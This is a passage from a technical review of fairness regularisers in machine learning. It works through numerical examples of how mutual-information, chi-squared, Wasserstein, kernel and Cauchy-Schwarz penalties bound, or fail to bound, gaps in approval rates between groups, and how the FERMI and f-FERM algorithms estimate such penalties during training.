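I(Ŷ; S | Y) ≤ I(Z; S | Y)

A cap on I(Z; S | Y) therefore limits the equal opportunity and equalised odds gaps of every such classifier, but only for the label Y in the cap. A cap on I(Z; S) involves no label, so it limits the parity gap for every task.

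Suppose Z records only whether an applicant would repay, with repayment rates of 60% in group A and 20% in group B. For a vendor predicting repayment, I(Z; S | Y) is zero, so no classifier on Z can have a gap in true or false positive rates between the groups. A second vendor uses Z to predict whether the applicant will move house, which is unrelated to both repayment and group. If this vendor predicts a move for everyone who would repay, its true positive rates are 60% in group A and 20% in group B.

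A representation can meet the condition for every possible label only if it is the same for everyone. If it differs between people, there is a test on Z that some people pass and others fail. The label could then be positive for people in group A who pass and people in group B who fail, in which case a vendor who approves everyone who passes has a true positive rate of 100% in group A and zero in group B. (If nobody in group A passes or nobody in group B fails, swapping the groups gives a label that works.) Such a label is contrived, but it shows why the developer must know the task in advance. When Luo and colleagues extend their method beyond demographic parity, they assume that the labels of the later task are available. They run their fairness test separately among people with each label and, for equalised odds, take the worse result.

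### Errors in the recorded labels

All of these bounds compare people with the same *recorded* label. Suppose that 60% of each group would repay. The records are correct for group A, but only a third of the people in group B who would repay are recorded as such, so the group's recorded rate is 20%. A model that reproduces the records perfectly has a conditional penalty of zero, but its true positive rate among people who would actually repay is 100% in group A and 33% in group B.

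The possible damage has a simple limit. For each group, let e_s be the larger of two error rates: the share of truly positive people whom the records mark negative, and the share of recorded positives who are truly negative. The group's true positive rate can change by at most e_s when the truth replaces the records, so

true gap ≤ recorded gap + e_i + e_j

With 5% errors in each group, the true gap can be 10 percentage points larger than the recorded one. Lowering the penalty further does not reduce this possible difference, because the error rates do not depend on the model.

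Label errors can cause a false equal opportunity gap even when they are equally common in both groups. Suppose again that the true repayment rates are 60% in group A and 20% in group B, and that the records get a random 10% of labels wrong in each group. Of the recorded positives, 93% are truly positive in group A but only 69% in group B, where there were more negatives to mislabel. A model that predicts true repayment perfectly would therefore have an equal opportunity gap of 0.24 when measured against the recorded labels, and the penalty would push it towards less accurate predictions.

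Lowy and colleagues say their method assumes accurate and fair labels, and they warn that conditional criteria can amplify discrimination already in the data. Their example is a lender whose records mark racial minorities as higher risks. The lender charges them more interest, the higher payments lead to more defaults, and the new records appear to confirm the old ones. They suggest that a penalised model could then be less fair than an unpenalised one.

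### The trade-off between equalised odds and prediction

In *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, Xu (2026) studies how much predictive power is lost by keeping the conditional penalty small. Violation and utility are both measured in nats. The violation is I(Ŷ; S | Y), and the utility is I(Ŷ; Y), the information that the decision carries about the true label. The frontier is the highest utility available at each level of violation.

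For single models, this frontier can have any rising shape. Xu proves that it becomes concave if the developer may choose between models by a random draw and reveals which model made each decision. Utility and violation are then averages of the models' values, so the developer can reach any point on the straight line between two models. Mixing two models is enough to get arbitrarily close to the frontier. Concavity means that each further cut of the same size in the violation lowers utility by at least as much as the one before.

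This result applies to violations measured in nats and does not carry over directly to gaps. If a developer mixes equal parts of a model with no violation and one with a gap of 0.20, the mixture has half the second model's violation and half its gap. A single model with a gap of 0.10 would usually have about a quarter of the second model's violation.

A perfect predictor has no violation, so there need not be a trade-off. According to Xu, there is one if the features are independent of the group given the label and every label occurs in every group. Under these conditions, no model without a violation can be more useful than the best model that ignores the group. The independence condition is strong, and Xu acknowledges that raw data may not meet it.

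Xu also proves a guarantee for the penalty. It covers any bounded function of the decision and any bounded function of the group, provided each averages zero within every label. The covariance between the two functions, averaged over labels, is at most √(2I(Ŷ; S | Y)) times the functions' largest values. The guarantee is correct, but a covariance also depends on the group's share, so it can be small even when the gap is large. For the lender who approved 75% and 10% of good applicants, the average covariance between approval and membership of group B is 0.006, while the gap is 0.65.

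During training, Xu sorts each batch of records by label and averages the predicted probabilities of each group within each label. The penalty is the conditional mutual information computed from these averages. Xu divides the prediction error and the penalty each by the size of its gradient, then weights them by 1 − λ and λ, so that neither dominates because of its scale.

The penalty extends to many labels and groups without any change. Xu tests this on US census records with 20 occupations and nine race categories. The penalised model kept the violation at 0.0043 nats with an accuracy of 8.7%, where guessing at random gives 5%. But the data have 180 combinations of occupation and race, and for two combinations of average size the bound at 0.0043 nats is 0.88. Xu reports no gaps between groups for this task, so the low violation is weak evidence that the model treated the groups alike.

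Xu measured equalised odds gaps on the tasks with two labels and two groups. The next table gives the best accuracy of the penalised models within each limit on the gap, averaged over five splits of the data. "Random" decisions are yes with the predicted probability. "Cut-off" decisions are yes when that probability is above a threshold, which Xu tuned on the training data for both accuracy and a small gap. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs.

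| Data set and decisions | Gap up to 0.01 | Gap up to 0.02 | Gap up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random | 68.0% | 69.6% | 71.3% |
| Adult, cut-off | none | 75.1% | 79.1% |
| COMPAS, random | 54.6% | 56.0% | 56.5% |
| COMPAS, cut-off | none | none | 50.2% |
| CelebA, random | 54.5% | 71.0% | 77.4% |
| CelebA, cut-off | 48.2% | 48.2% | 83.5% |

With random decisions, the penalty produced small gaps on all three data sets, with a modest loss of accuracy on Adult and COMPAS and a large one on CelebA. On Adult, however, an unpenalised model that did not receive the protected attribute had a gap of 0.012 and an accuracy of 71.3%, which was higher than the penalised model's accuracy when its gap was limited to 0.02.

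Among the cut-off results, the 75.1% on Adult, the 50.2% on COMPAS and both 48.2% entries on CelebA come from models with λ = 1, which removes prediction error from the objective. These models rank a random positive above a random negative only about half the time, as chance would. The figure for Adult is as high as 75.1% only because about three quarters of the people in the data set have the same label. The penalty weights Xu reports for these data sets are multiples of 0.1, so a weight between 0.9 and 1 might have done better. Competing methods also did poorly under the 0.02 limit. None beat 75.1% on Adult, and the best reached 52.3% on COMPAS and 66.4% on CelebA.

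## From probability scores to yes-or-no decisions

Suppose a model gives every applicant in group A a score of 0.51 and every applicant in group B a score of 0.49, and the groups are equal in size. The chi-squared penalty is calculated as if each score were the chance of approval, so the selection rates are 51% and 49% and the penalty is only 0.0004. But a lender that approves everyone with a score of at least 0.5 approves all of group A and nobody in group B, so the demographic parity gap is 1, the largest possible.

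The bounds in the earlier sections still hold. With a penalty of 0.0004, they allow a gap of up to 0.02, which is the gap that results when a lender approves each applicant at random with a probability equal to the score. The lender with the cut-off makes different decisions, and those have a chi-squared dependence of 1.

Published methods often compute the penalty as if decisions were random, but then use a cut-off to make them. Lowy and colleagues assume, "as is standard", that the probability of each decision equals the model's output for it, so their ERMI penalty depends on the model only through each group's average scores. In f-FERM, Baharlouei and colleagues also average the model's outputs during training. In their experiments, however, the model predicts whichever label has the highest score, which for a yes-or-no decision means a cut-off at 0.5. They measure the gaps between groups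 in these cut-off decisions, and the penalty's value does not bound those gaps.

A penalty computed from each group's average score can be exactly zero even when approval rates differ widely. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.5, while 99% of group B score 0.495 and the other 1% score 0.995. Both groups average 0.5, so the penalty is zero, but approving everyone who scores at least 0.5 approves all of group A and only 1% of group B.

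### Random decisions, one cut-off or every cut-off

A developer can make the penalty match the decisions by randomizing them, approving each applicant with probability equal to their score. But this leads to more wrong decisions. If an applicant has a 90% chance of repaying, a cut-off at 0.5 is wrong 10% of the time, while approving with probability 0.9 is wrong 18% of the time. Two identical applicants can also get different answers, which many people would find hard to accept.

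Alternatively, the developer can measure the dependence between the group and the decision at the actual cut-off. The bounds then hold only for that cut-off. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, point out that cut-offs change in practice, for example when a college has more places or fewer applicants than the year before. In one of their toy examples, one group has scores of 0.35 and 0.55 and the other has 0.45 and 0.65. The gap is zero at a cut-off of 0.5 and one half at 0.6 (they print 0.67).

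Training on the gap at a single cut-off can make this fragility worse. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) reports that models constrained on this gap tend to place many people's scores very close to the cut-off. Slight changes in the data can then push people across it and break parity, and the paper found poor results on new data for this reason.

The most demanding option is to limit the information in the score itself. A decision at any cut-off is a function of the score R, so the earlier guarantee for representations applies with R in place of Z:

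Δ at any cut-off ≤ √[(I(R; S)/2)(1/π_i + 1/π_j)]

The bound also covers randomized decisions and rules other than cut-offs, such as approving only people with middling scores. For the scores of 0.51 and 0.49, I(R; S) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the bound correctly allows any gap between the groups.

Han and colleagues measure the same kind of dependence with the area between the two groups' score densities. They call this area the total variation distance, but it is the L1 distance. Half of it is therefore the largest gap that any rule using only the score can produce. For one penalised model on Adult, the area was 0.81, and the gap between the sexes after the cut-off was 15.6 percentage points. Another rule using the same scores could have produced a gap of about 40 points.

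This option can be too strict for a lender who only uses cut-offs. If every score in group A ended in an even digit and every score in group B in an odd one, the score would identify the group exactly, yet the gap between the groups could be tiny at every cut-off. The lender could instead limit the largest gap over all cut-offs, known as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. If it will use only five particular cut-offs, it can sort the scores into the six bands between them and limit how much information the band gives about the group.

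### What average scores reveal about a cut-off

A group's average score is its approval rate averaged over all cut-offs between 0 and 1. The difference between two groups' average scores is therefore the average gap between their approval rates, counted as positive at cut-offs where group A's rate is higher and negative where group B's is. Gaps in opposite directions cancel, and a large gap over a narrow range of cut-offs adds little to the average. In the opening example, the gap is 1 for cut-offs between 0.49 and 0.51 and zero elsewhere, so the average is 0.02.

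Han and colleagues prove half of this relation, that the difference in average scores is at most the average size of the gap. They also state that the gap must equal the difference in averages at some cut-off, which is true if the scores have a continuous distribution but not in general. In the opening example, the averages differ by 0.02, but the gap is 0 or 1 at every cut-off.

Average scores are more informative when the model is confident. Let u_s be the average distance in group s between a person's score and the decision at a cut-off of 0.5, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. A score of 0.9 is 0.1 from its decision, and so is a score of 0.1. Swapping scores for decisions changes a group's average by at most u_s, so

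gap at 0.5 ≤ difference in average scores + u_i + u_j

For the scores of 0.51 and 0.49, this gives 0.02 + 0.49 + 0.49 = 1, which is the true gap. If nearly all scores were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, the cut-off could add only about 0.04 to the difference in averages.

A developer could push the scores towards 0 and 1 by using a steeper function to produce them. But a steep function is nearly flat away from the cut-off, so most applicants would contribute very little to the gradient used in training. Real scores are also often uncertain because the outcome itself is uncertain. In the experiment on Adult by Han and colleagues, the penalty cut the difference in average scores from 25.9 to 1.3 percentage points, but the gap after applying the cut-off fell only from 21.8 to 15.6.

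### A surrogate for the cut-off decision

*A differentiable and uncertainty-aware mutual information regularizer for bias mitigation* (Incremona, Pozzi and colleagues, 2026) aims to penalise the mutual information between the group and the yes-or-no decision made by applying a cut-off to the score. Because that quantity has no useful gradient, the paper replaces the decision with a random one that is positive with probability equal to the score. The core of the penalty is therefore the mutual information computed from each group's average score, much as in the prejudice remover of Kamishima and colleagues.

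The method adds two refinements. It smooths the counts of each combination of features by using data from similar combinations, because many combinations occur only once or twice. It also uses *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the neural network, and averages the penalty over ten runs with different parts switched off.

The core penalty, before these refinements, can exceed the true information in the cut-off decision, although Incremona and colleagues claim it cannot. They treat the random decision as a noisy copy of the cut-off decision and apply the data-processing inequality, on the grounds that noise cannot add information about the group. But the amount of noise depends on the applicant's score, which can carry information about the group that the cut-off removed. Suppose groups A and B are of equal size, and everyone in A scores 0.9 while everyone in B scores 0.6. A cut-off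 at 0.5 approves everyone, so the true information is zero, but the penalty is 0.063 nats. Training would then give up accuracy to reduce the penalty, even though the groups' approval rates are already equal.

They also claim that the true information exceeds the surrogate by at most the highest entropy of any applicant's score. This claim matters more for a guarantee, and it is correct for a cut-off at 0.5. Let e be the probability that the random decision differs from the cut-off decision for a randomly chosen applicant. Someone who knows the random decision only needs to learn whether the two differ to work out the cut-off decision, and the entropy of that question is h(e). Therefore

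I(cut-off decision; S) ≤ surrogate + h(e)

This is slightly stronger than the published version, in which a single applicant with a score of 0.5 raises the limit to ln 2 and makes it useless. Both versions hold with equality in the opening example, where the surrogate is 0.0002 nats, the true information is 0.6931 nats, and the difference is h(0.49).

The inequality limits the gap only weakly. With a surrogate of zero, two equal groups and e = 0.1, it allows 0.325 nats, which by Pinsker's inequality permits a gap of up to about 0.81. If scores differ from decisions by 0.1 on average in each group, and the groups have equal average scores, the simple bound with u_i and u_j allows a gap of only 0.20.

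The published inequality fails at other cut-offs, although Incremona and colleagues allow for them in their set-up. Suppose a lender approves scores of at least 0.05, and everyone in group A scores 0.06 while everyone in group B scores 0.04. The true information is again 0.69 nats and the surrogate is about 0.001, but the highest entropy of any score is 0.23. Because the cut-off separates people whose scores are all close to zero, the inequality can fail even when the model appears confident.

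Incremona and colleagues draw another overstated conclusion from their argument for dropout. Because mutual information is convex, the average penalty over the ten runs is at least as large as the penalty of the averaged scores. They conclude that the penalty is conservative because "it may overestimate dependence, but never underestimate it". The claim is true for random decisions made with the averaged scores, but it is false for the cut-off decision and contradicts their own measurements.

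Those measurements compared the surrogate with the true information on synthetic data, in six bins of people grouped by how uncertain their scores were. The surrogate was within 2% of the true value for the most confident predictions and 20–25% too low for the most uncertain ones.

An underestimate of 20–25% looks surprisingly small. If every score in a bin were 0.6 or 0.4, the difference in average scores would be a fifth of the gap in decisions. Since mutual information grows roughly with the square of the gap, the surrogate would be about 96% too low. An error of 20–25% would correspond to scores of about 0.94 and 0.06, far from the cut-off. The penalty did halve the true information in the model's decisions on this data, so it can work well as a training signal, but the measurements do not justify using its final value as a limit.

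### Covariance constraints

Some methods use a classifier's raw output f(x) instead of a probability, and approve an applicant if f(x) is positive. Zafar and colleagues constrain the covariance between this output and group membership. For two groups, the covariance is π(1 − π) times the difference in their average outputs, where π is one group's share of the population. Like a penalty on average scores, it can therefore be zero even when the groups' approval rates differ.

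Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) prove in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that adding a constant to every output leaves the covariance unchanged, although it can change who gets approved. In the earlier example of zero correlation, where group A scores 0 and group B is split between 1 and −1, the gap at a cut-off of 0.5 is one half. If the developer adds 2 to every score, the lender approves everyone and the gap disappears, but the covariance is still zero.

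*Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) arrives at the same constraint by a route that seems to promise a guarantee. If outputs lie between −M and M, the indicator of a positive output is at most 1 + f(x)/M, and its negative is at most −f(x)/M. Putting both into the formula for the gap gives a valid upper bound:

approval rate in group A − approval rate in group B ≤ 1 + (difference in average outputs)/M

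To guarantee a gap of at most Δ in either direction, the developer must keep the difference in average outputs between −d and d, where d = M(Δ − 1). For any Δ below 1, d is negative and no classifier can satisfy the constraint. In practice the developer picks a positive d, which permits a gap above 1. The constraint also does not depend on the cut-off, as in the proof by Lohaus and colleagues.

This problem is worse with flexible models. In a group of 1,000 people, raising one approved person's output from 1 to 501 raises the group's average by 0.5 and changes no decisions. Lohaus and colleagues argue that complex classifiers tend to satisfy the constraint in roughly this way, by changing the outputs of a few selected people. When they trained such classifiers on 1,000 records from the Adult dataset, tightening the fairness constraint had no effect on the gap unless they also forced the model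 to be simple.

*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes a later constraint by Zafar and colleagues that replaces the indicator with min(0, f(x)). This ignores how far above the boundary people are, so inflating the outputs of approved people no longer helps satisfy the constraint. But if everyone in group A has an output of −0.01 and everyone in group B has a positive one, the groups' averages of min(0, f(x)) differ by only 0.01, even though the gap in approval rates is 1.

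Lohaus and colleagues also examined a method by Wu and colleagues that combines an upper and a lower bound on the gap and does come with a guarantee. On a toy data set, no classifier satisfied both constraints when the developer set the permitted gap to 1.13 or less in each direction. Any larger setting guarantees nothing, because no gap can exceed 1.

Their own method, SearchFair, trains with the smooth penalty but measures fairness by the gap in actual decisions. It penalises the gap in one direction only, so that a penalty weight of zero favours one group and a large enough weight favours the other. They prove that, under certain conditions, the gap changes continuously with the weight, so it must be zero at some weight in between. SearchFair finds this weight by repeatedly halving the search interval, ten times in their experiments. The smooth penalty can approximate the gap poorly, as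 long as changing its weight moves the gap from one sign to the other.

The proof requires a strongly convex training objective, which rules out ordinary neural networks. It also doesn't guarantee accuracy. On Adult, all the methods that achieved parity came close to giving everyone the same answer. Still, any developer can measure the gap at the cut-off and adjust λ until the gap is small enough, which does not require any link between the penalty's value and the gap.

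### Wasserstein and kernel distances

A penalty can also compare the groups' whole score distributions without using mutual information. The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance by which scores must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. For scores between 0 and 1, it equals the average size of the gap over all cut-offs, as Han and colleagues point out. Gaps in opposite directions no longer cancel, so a distance of zero means no gap at any cut-off. A small distance does not rule out a wide gap at some cut-offs, because a wide gap over a narrow range adds little to the average. In the opening example, the distance is 0.02.

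A limit on how tightly scores cluster closes this loophole. Suppose neither group's score density exceeds C, so that no interval of width w contains more than a share Cw of either group. If the gap is Δ at some cut-off, then moving the cut-off by a small distance w in either direction can shrink the gap by at most Cw. The gap therefore takes a distance of at least Δ/C to vanish on each side, and the area under it is at least Δ²/C. That area is part of the Wasserstein distance W, so

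Δ at any cut-off ≤ √(C · W)

With C = 5, a Wasserstein distance of 0.002 guarantees a gap of at most 0.10, but with C = 50 the same guarantee requires a distance of 0.0002. The developer has to check the density near the cut-off in particular, because *Fair and Accurate Regression* found that constrained models' scores cluster there.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares the groups through a kernel, a function that measures how similar two scores are. A common choice is κ(r, r′) = exp(−(r − r′)²/(2σ²)), where the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The squared discrepancy is

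MMD² = average κ within group A + average κ within group B − 2 × average κ between the groups

With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same. But differences between scores much smaller than the bandwidth σ barely affect it, while a cut-off can separate any two different scores. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.51 and everyone in the other scores 0.49. A cut-off of 0.5 gives a gap of 1, but MMD² is only 0.04 at a bandwidth of 0.1. Reducing the bandwidth to 0.01 raises MMD² to 1.73, but with scores of 0.501 and 0.499 it is 0.04 again. For any fixed bandwidth, the two groups' scores can be close enough that MMD is tiny and the gap is still 1.

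The *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) uses the same idea to compare the joint distribution of score and group with the product of their marginals. For two groups, with a group kernel that is 1 for members of the same group and 0 otherwise, it equals 2π²(1 − π)² times MMD². It has the same blind spot and also depends strongly on group size. The factor is 0.125 for equal groups, 0.016 for a 10% minority and 0.0002 for a 1% minority. The corresponding factor in chi-squared dependence, π(1 − π), falls only to 0.0099 for a 1% minority.

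### The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence

In December 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, proposed a penalty based on the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence between two groups' prediction distributions p and q:

D_CS(p, q) = −ln [ (∫pq)² / (∫p² ∫q²) ]

The fraction in the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is 1 if the distributions are the same and 0 if they do not overlap. During training, its three integrals are estimated with a kernel, using the same averages within and between groups as MMD. MMD measures the distance between the two kernel summaries, while the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence measures the angle between them.

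The next table compares these measures for the two pairs of scores used above, with equal groups and a kernel bandwidth of 0.1.

| Measure | A scores 0.51, B scores 0.49 | A scores 0.90, B scores 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at a cut-off of 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Mutual information, random decision | 0.0002 | 0.063 |
| Mutual information, cut-off decision | 0.693 | 0 |
| Mutual information, full score | 0.693 | 0.693 |
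| Covariance | 0.005 | 0.075 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| MMD² | 0.04 | 1.98 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz, kernel estimate | 0.04 | 9.0 |

Every penalty is far smaller for the model with the gap of 1, except the two measures based on the cut-off decision or the full score.

To limit the gap between groups, a developer needs to know that a large gap forces the penalty to be large. Pinsker's inequality establishes this for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Liu and colleagues argue that their divergence, D_CS, gives a "tighter bound", citing a proposition that, for Gaussian distributions, it is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence in either direction. But Pinsker's inequality does not carry over to a smaller quantity, so the proposition does not show that a small D_CS limits the gap. Half the Kullback-Leibler divergence, for example, is also never larger than the whole, without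 giving a better guarantee.

The proposition is also false for the divergence as the paper defines it. The proof uses a formula for Gaussians that gives half the value of the definition above. Suppose scores are Gaussian, with means 0.20 apart and standard deviations of 0.05 in group A and 0.10 in group B. Then D_CS is 3.42, which is larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence of A from B, 2.32. With the missing factor of two restored, either measure can be the smaller.

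For yes-or-no decisions, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence does have a useful bound. If the two groups' selection rates are a and b, the vectors (a, 1 − a) and (b, 1 − b) meet at an angle whose sine is at least |a − b|, which gives

Δ ≤ √(1 − e^(−D_CS))

The bound does not depend on the size of either group. For the lender who approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B, D_CS is 0.148 and the bound is 0.37. The actual gap is 0.20, so the bound is loose but informative.

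No such bound exists for scores with many values. Suppose 10% of each group has the same score, perhaps a default for people with no credit history. The other 90% of group A is spread evenly over 8,100 different scores above the cut-off, and the other 90% of group B over 8,100 different scores below it. The shared score contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to each of the three integrals (here sums). The remaining scores add 8,100 × (0.9/8,100)² = 0.0001 to the sum for each group, and nothing to the sum for the overlap. Therefore

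D_CS = −ln(0.01² / 0.0101²) ≈ 0.02

The total variation distance and the gap at the cut-off are both 0.9. Squaring the probabilities makes the 10% of people with a common score count a hundred times as much as the 90% with rare scores. By contrast, mutual information is 0.62 nats for groups of equal size, close to its maximum of 0.69.

This example also shows that the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence violates the data-processing inequality. If the lender approves the people with the shared score, the selection rates are 100% and 10%, and the divergence rises from 0.02 for the scores to 4.4 for the decisions. A small divergence between the scores therefore doesn't limit the divergence between the decisions, so we can't combine it with the bound for yes-or-no decisions to limit the gap in selection rates.

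The kernel estimate would detect this case. With a bandwidth of 0.1, which blurs neighbouring scores together, the estimate is about 3 if the scores above the cut-off fill the range from 0.5 to 1, those below it fill the range from 0 to 0.5, and the shared score is 0.5. But the same blurring hides the difference between 0.51 and 0.49. Liu and colleagues report small gaps in their experiments, and the penalty may well train good models, but a developer would have to measure the gap at the cut-off to confirm this.

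## Estimating and minimising the penalty during training

The bounds in the earlier sections apply to the true penalty, but a training algorithm has only an estimate of it, usually from a small random batch of records at each step, and the estimate can be far off. Suppose a lender approves both groups at the same rate. In a batch of 64 applicants, the observed rates will differ by chance, and the chi-squared dependence computed from the batch will average about 0.016. That is higher than the true value of 0.0144 for the lender in the worked example, whose approval rates differ by 20 percentage points.

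### The bias in small batches

A *plug-in estimate* treats observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. If decisions are independent of group, the plug-in estimate of chi-squared dependence from n records averages

(k − 1)(m − 1) / (n − 1)

where k is the number of groups in the batch and m the number of outcomes. For two groups, two outcomes and 64 records this is 1/63, or 0.016. For eight groups it is 0.11. The sizes of the groups make no difference. Mutual information has about half as much bias.

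These figures are for counted decisions. Most penalties instead use predicted probabilities, which are less noisy. For a yes-or-no decision, this reduces the average to about σ²/(q(1 − q)) times its value for counted decisions, where σ² is the variance of the predicted probabilities and q is the overall selection rate.

This error depends on the model and is smallest when everyone has nearly the same score. Training on batch estimates therefore pushes the model toward giving everyone similar scores, even when the groups' average scores are already equal. A constant error would not have this effect, because it would not change the slope of the penalty, which is what training follows.

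In a quadratic approximation for *log loss* (the average of −ln of the probability that the model gives to the true label), training shrinks each score's distance from the overall rate to about 1/(1 + 2λ/(n − 1)) of its accurate value. With λ = 100 and batches of n = 64, this fraction is about a quarter. If 30% of applicants would repay, someone with a 60% chance of repaying would get a score of about 0.37, which is below a cut-off of 0.5.

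A batch of one record contains only one group, so the plug-in estimate is always zero and the penalty has no effect.

The prediction error is a plain average over records, so an estimate from a random batch is right on average. A batch estimate of a divergence is generally biased, because a divergence squares the group frequencies or takes their logarithms, and the average of a nonlinear function is generally not the function of the average. Baharlouei and colleagues point out that the resulting bias in the gradient can keep stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, from converging even on very well-behaved objectives.

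Larger batches reduce the bias in proportion to their size, but they need more memory. In *Dr. FERMI* (Baharlouei and Razaviyayn, 2023), training needed more than 4 gigabytes when each step used all the data, and less than 0.8 gigabytes with batches of eight.

### Chi-squared dependence as a maximum

Lowy and colleagues remove the bias by rewriting the penalty. Their algorithm, called FERMI, relies on the identity

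χ²(Ŷ; S) = max over W of [2 Tr(W P_ŷs P_s^(−1/2)) − Tr(W P_ŷ Wᵀ) − 1]

Here P_ŷ and P_s are diagonal matrices that hold the probabilities of the outcomes and of the groups, P_ŷs is the table of joint probabilities, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. W is a matrix of free numbers with a row for each group and a column for each outcome. (It has nothing to do with the W in the earlier table of bounds.) Written out cell by cell, the expression in brackets is

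Σ [2 W_sŷ P(ŷ, s)/√P(s) − W_sŷ² P(ŷ)] − 1

Each term is a downward-facing parabola in one entry of W, with its peak at

W_sŷ = P(s | ŷ) / √P(s)

Putting these peaks back into the sum gives Σ P(ŷ, s)²/(P(ŷ)P(s)) − 1, which is the chi-squared dependence.

Apart from scaling, each entry of the best W is the probability of a group given a decision. In the worked example, group B makes up 6.25% of approved applicants and 13.5% of refused ones, and scaling these shares gives group B's two entries in W, 0.198 and 0.426.

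The rewritten penalty is useful because, for a fixed W, it is linear in the model's probabilities. If F_j(x) is the probability that the model gives to outcome j, then a record with features x and group s contributes

ψ = Σ_j F_j(x) [2 W_sj/√P(s) − Σ_r W_rj²] − 1

where r runs over the groups. The penalty is the plain average of ψ over all records. A randomly drawn record therefore gives an unbiased gradient, and so does a batch of any size. The group shares P(s) do not depend on the model, so the algorithm counts them once, from the full data, before training starts.

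With the lender's best W, raising the approval probability of one applicant from group B lowers that applicant's ψ at a rate of 1.44. Lowering the probability of one applicant from group A lowers that applicant's ψ at a rate of 0.16. The penalty therefore has about nine times as much effect on each member of the smaller group, which partly makes up for their small number.

### The descent-ascent updates

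FERMI starts with W at zero and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a random batch of records.
2. Move the model's parameters θ a small step downhill on the prediction error plus λψ, averaged over the batch.
3. Move W a small step uphill on the same average of λψ.

The algorithm also pulls W back into a large ball around zero whenever it leaves. The convergence proof uses this step, but Lowy and colleagues found it unnecessary in their experiments.

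The gradient is unbiased only for the current W. If W is out of date, the model follows the gradient of a quantity that is smaller than the true penalty by Σ P(ŷ)(W_sŷ − W*_sŷ)², where W* is the best W. For example, if W still has the values that would be best if the groups had equal approval rates, the estimated penalty is zero for every model, so it would give the lender with the gap of 0.20 no incentive to change. W therefore has to keep up with changes in the model, and the theorem uses a smaller step for θ than for W.

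Lowy and colleagues prove that FERMI reaches an ε-stationary point after a number of gradient evaluations proportional to ε⁻⁵, with any batch size. At such a point, the slope of the full objective is at most ε on average over the algorithm's random draws. Halving ε multiplies the limit on the number of evaluations by 32. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The loss and the model's probabilities change smoothly with θ, with limits on their slopes and on how fast those slopes change.
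- Every group appears in the data.
- The average predicted probability of every outcome stays above some fixed positive number throughout training.

The last condition gives each parabola in W a minimum curvature. Without it the algorithm still converges, but the number of evaluations grows as ε⁻⁸, so halving ε multiplies that number by 256. Lowy and colleagues expect the condition to hold in practice, and it does for standard classifiers whose parameters stay within a bounded region.

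However, the limit also contains the cube of a condition number, which grows at least in inverse proportion to the probability of the rarest outcome. For a university that admits 5% of its applicants, the limit is at least a thousand times higher than for one that admits half. Because this is an upper limit, actual training may be much faster.

The theorem covers a model picked at random from all the training steps, whereas most developers keep the last one.

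### The same method for other divergences

Baharlouei and colleagues extend the method to other f-divergences. For a convex function f, the *convex conjugate* is

f*(a) = max over t of [a·t − f(t)]

For the functions used here, taking the conjugate twice gives back f, which means that f(t) is the maximum over a of a·t − f*(a). Applying this to every cell of the table of outcomes and groups gives

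D_f = max over A of Σ [A_ŷs P(ŷ, s) − f*(A_ŷs) P(ŷ)P(s)]

For fixed A and fixed group shares, this is again linear in the model's probabilities. The algorithm alternates between θ and A, as FERMI does. The best entry of A for a cell depends only on t, the ratio of the cell's actual probability to its probability under independence. For approved applicants from group B in the worked example, t is 0.03/0.048 = 0.625.

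| Penalty | f*(a) | Best a | Best a at t = 0.625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | a + a²/4 | 2(t − 1) | −0.75 |
| Kullback-Leibler | e^(a − 1) | 1 + ln t | 0.53 |
| Reverse Kullback-Leibler | −1 − ln(−a) | −1/t | −1.60 |
| Squared Hellinger | a/(1 − a) | 1 − 1/√t | −0.26 |
| Jensen-Shannon | −ln(2 − e^a) | ln(2t/(t + 1)) | −0.26 |
| Total variation | a, for a from −½ to ½ | −½ if t < 1, ½ if t > 1 | −0.50 |

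The table also suggests which penalties will be hard to train with. If group B's approval rate fell towards zero, the best a would approach −2 for chi-squared and stay at −½ for total variation, but it would fall without limit for the other four. For those four, an algorithm that moves a in small steps would underestimate the penalty for a long time when group B is almost never approved. For total variation, the kink at zero makes the best a jump between −½ and ½ whenever a cell crosses its value under independence, so near parity the penalty can keep reversing the direction in which it pushes the model.

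For all six penalties, Baharlouei and colleagues prove convergence to an ε-stationary point at a rate of ε⁻⁸, with any batch size. For chi-squared, the extra curvature improves this to ε⁻⁵, as in FERMI. More elaborate algorithms achieve ε⁻⁶ in general, but they have nested loops and more settings to tune. In the experiments by Baharlouei and colleagues, the step size was 10⁻⁵ for the model and 10⁻⁶ for A, whereas FERMI's theorem uses the larger step size for A. The two gradients differ in scale, so A did not necessarily lag behind the model, but a developer should check for this.

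A penalty on decisions is easy to check after training. The developer can run all the records through the model once and compute the penalty from the resulting frequencies. Baharlouei and colleagues also use such a pass during training, in a version of their method for changing populations. The full pass gives exact frequencies, and a small batch gives an unbiased estimate of how those frequencies change with θ. Combining them by the chain rule gives an unbiased estimate of the penalty's gradient. This requires a full pass over the data at every step, but the pass needs relatively little memory because it does not compute gradients.

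### Adversaries underestimate the information in a representation

Counting does not work for a representation Z with several continuous dimensions. Hardly any two people have exactly the same Z, so each observed value of Z belongs to one person and identifies that person's group. The plug-in estimate of I(Z; S) is then the full entropy H(S), regardless of how much information Z actually carries about S.

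A popular alternative is to train an *adversary*, a second model that tries to predict the group from Z, while the first model learns a representation that defeats it. The adversary's log loss can't be lower than the uncertainty about the group that remains once Z is known, so

I(Z; S) ≥ H(S) − (the adversary's log loss)

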